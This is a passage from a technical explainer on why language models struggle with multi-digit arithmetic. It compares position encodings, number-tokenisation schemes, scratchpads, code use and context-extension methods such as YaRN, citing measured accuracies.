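| Random tags | 7 | 86 | 91 | 100 |

The model with absolute position encodings learned to add five-digit numbers but could barely do so in dialogue, where the digits appeared at different positions. Adding random spaces during training varied the digits' positions and largely fixed this. Removing the position encodings worked even better in dialogue, but the model then got only 1% of plain sums right. Shen and colleagues regard this as instability, and random tags were the safer choice across both formats.

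The plain training sums had as many digits as the test sums, so this experiment tests transfer between formats, not length generalisation. Shen and colleagues generalised from 10 digits to 12 with a scratchpad that repeats the remaining digits at each step. Abacus embeddings and position coupling have since surpassed that result, but on sums without surrounding text.

### Digit positions in ordinary text

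Abacus embeddings work alongside rotary embeddings or FIRE, but a general model that used them would need single-digit tokens and numbers written with the units digit first. Software could reverse every number in the training text, as McLeish and colleagues suggest, and restore the usual digit order in the model's output, but it would also reverse years and telephone numbers unless it could distinguish them from other numbers.

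Writing a number's length first avoids the need for reversing the digits. NumeroLogic, which *ANI* (2026) uses as a baseline, puts the digit count before each number, so 42 becomes 2:42. The model has already read the count when it reaches the 4, so it can work out that the 4 stands for tens. The model also has to write the count before the answer, so it must first work out whether the final carry adds a digit.

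### One token for a whole number

If each number is a single token, attention has no separate digits to align. xVal replaces every number with the same token and multiplies that token's learned vector by the number's value. The vectors for 653 and 654 then differ by only 0.15% in length, which makes exact sums of long numbers difficult. According to *ANI*, xVal also often fails on numbers used as names, such as identifiers, because it replaces numbers without regard to context. FoNE, which represents each digit with a cosine and a sine, keeps the digits exact.

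BitTokens, the scheme in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), also gives each number one token. Its advantage depends heavily on the task. The scores below come from models trained jointly on text and several numerical tasks, with each task capped at 10% of the training. Higher scores mean answers closer to the correct values.

| Task | Single-digit tokens | BitTokens |
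| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Multiplication | 0.797 | 0.985 |
| Division | 0.550 | 0.983 |
| Mean of a list | 0.779 | 0.381 |

Addition gained nothing, and with higher caps the digit tokens did slightly better. Multiplication and division gained most, which is consistent with their answer digits depending on many digit pairs at once. These scores don't measure performance on longer numbers. A single token also has a fixed number of entries, so it can store only a limited number of exact digits, and length generalisation can't extend beyond that limit.

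### Measured accuracy without written steps

Bie and colleagues asked seven systems to add two numbers of up to 100 digits, using 100 sums at each length and requesting only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every system except one that could run code, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the breakdown of errors is still informative. Across all the systems, 8,081 wrong answers were consistent only with misalignment, 9,347 only with a wrong carry in a borderline column, and 543 with both.

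A better position scheme could therefore remove at most some of these errors. The carry errors behaved largely as if they were independent, with about the same risk in each borderline column. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 100-digit sum has around 20 of them, and a 1% risk in each would leave 82% of answers correct even with perfect alignment. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly alignment errors.

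Small open models from 2026 still have trouble multiplying short numbers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three by four, with no room for written steps. Qwen3.5 got 60.8% right with 0.8 billion parameters and 56.4% with 2 billion. Gemma 4 E2B got 28.8%. Nearly half of the problems had two two-digit factors, so these averages overstate accuracy on longer products. With two three-digit factors, the larger Qwen model got 26.5% right and Gemma got 2.6%.

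Both families use single-digit tokens, so tokenisation does not explain the gap between them. Position errors don't seem to be the main problem for the larger Qwen model either. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. Reading a digit from the wrong column would not produce that pattern. Its wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average.

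Training on arithmetic in a suitable format improves accuracy far more than increasing model size. In 2023, Shen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 300,000 multiplication problems, with the factors padded and the answer written from the units digit first. Without a scratchpad, the model multiplied pairs of 12-digit numbers almost perfectly and pairs of 15-digit numbers with 84% accuracy. Both lengths were within its training range.

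Sah calculated the weights for an arithmetic circuit instead of training them, then added the circuit to existing models. With it, Granite 4.2 3B scored 99.2% and Qwen 3.5 4B scored 100% on six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples gave 42.2% and 61.7%. The circuits have a fixed width of four to eight digits. Like the hand-set adders in the AdderBoard contest, they show what the architecture can represent but do not address longer numbers.

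### What written steps and code contribute

Written steps can change the alignment problem. When Singh and Strouse prompted GPT-3.5 to repeat a sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. The model had converted a bad grouping of digits into a good one with the same position scheme. Accuracy with written steps is therefore poor evidence about a position scheme. Asking for only the answer doesn't rule out intermediate steps in models such as GPT-5, which can reason before they reply.

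Code removes both alignment and carrying from the model's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script when it had the option, and did far better than the other systems. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not use code or miscopied the result. Copying a 100-digit number still requires the model to keep its place, but is easier than addition, which requires keeping three places at once.

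### Longer context windows

Several methods stretch the context window of a rotary model, the length of text it can handle. Position Interpolation extends the window from a training length $L_0$ to a longer length $L_1$ by replacing position $m$ with

$$m' = m\,\frac{L_0}{L_1},$$

so all angles stay within the trained range. The cost is that neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart, as Li points out. When the window grows from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the fastest pair turns 3.6° per token instead of 57°. If a head relied on that pair alone, a token next to the target would score 99.8% as much as the target, compared with 54% before. For a head that has to pick out one digit, this is a step backwards unless further training corrects it.

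NTK-aware scaling avoids most of this loss by changing the base $b$ of the rotation speeds. With $s = L_1/L_0$ and $d$ entries per head, the new base is

$$b' = b\,s^{\,d/(d-2)}.$$

The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest rotates $s$ times more slowly, and the others fall in between. YaRN also treats fast and slow pairs differently, and it adjusts how sharply attention concentrates.

Two 100-digit numbers and their sum take about 300 single-digit tokens, far fewer than the thousands in a typical training window, so the model has already trained on every distance involved. It still has to work out which of those distances leads to the matching digit, and neither method helps with that, because both only stretch the window. Interpolation did help in experiments by Shimizu and colleagues, but their small models had trained only on short sequences, so longer sums also brought unfamiliar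 positions.

Results on other tasks show a similar limit. Hu and colleagues applied YaRN to a full-attention model trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. At twice that length, YaRN raised the model's accuracy at finding a single fact from 0% to 99%. It raised accuracy at following a chain of variable assignments from 0% to only 21%, half the score at the training length. At four times the training length, accuracy on the chain task was 6%. Restoring the angles was enough for a lookup by content, but helped much less on a task in which each step determines where to look next.
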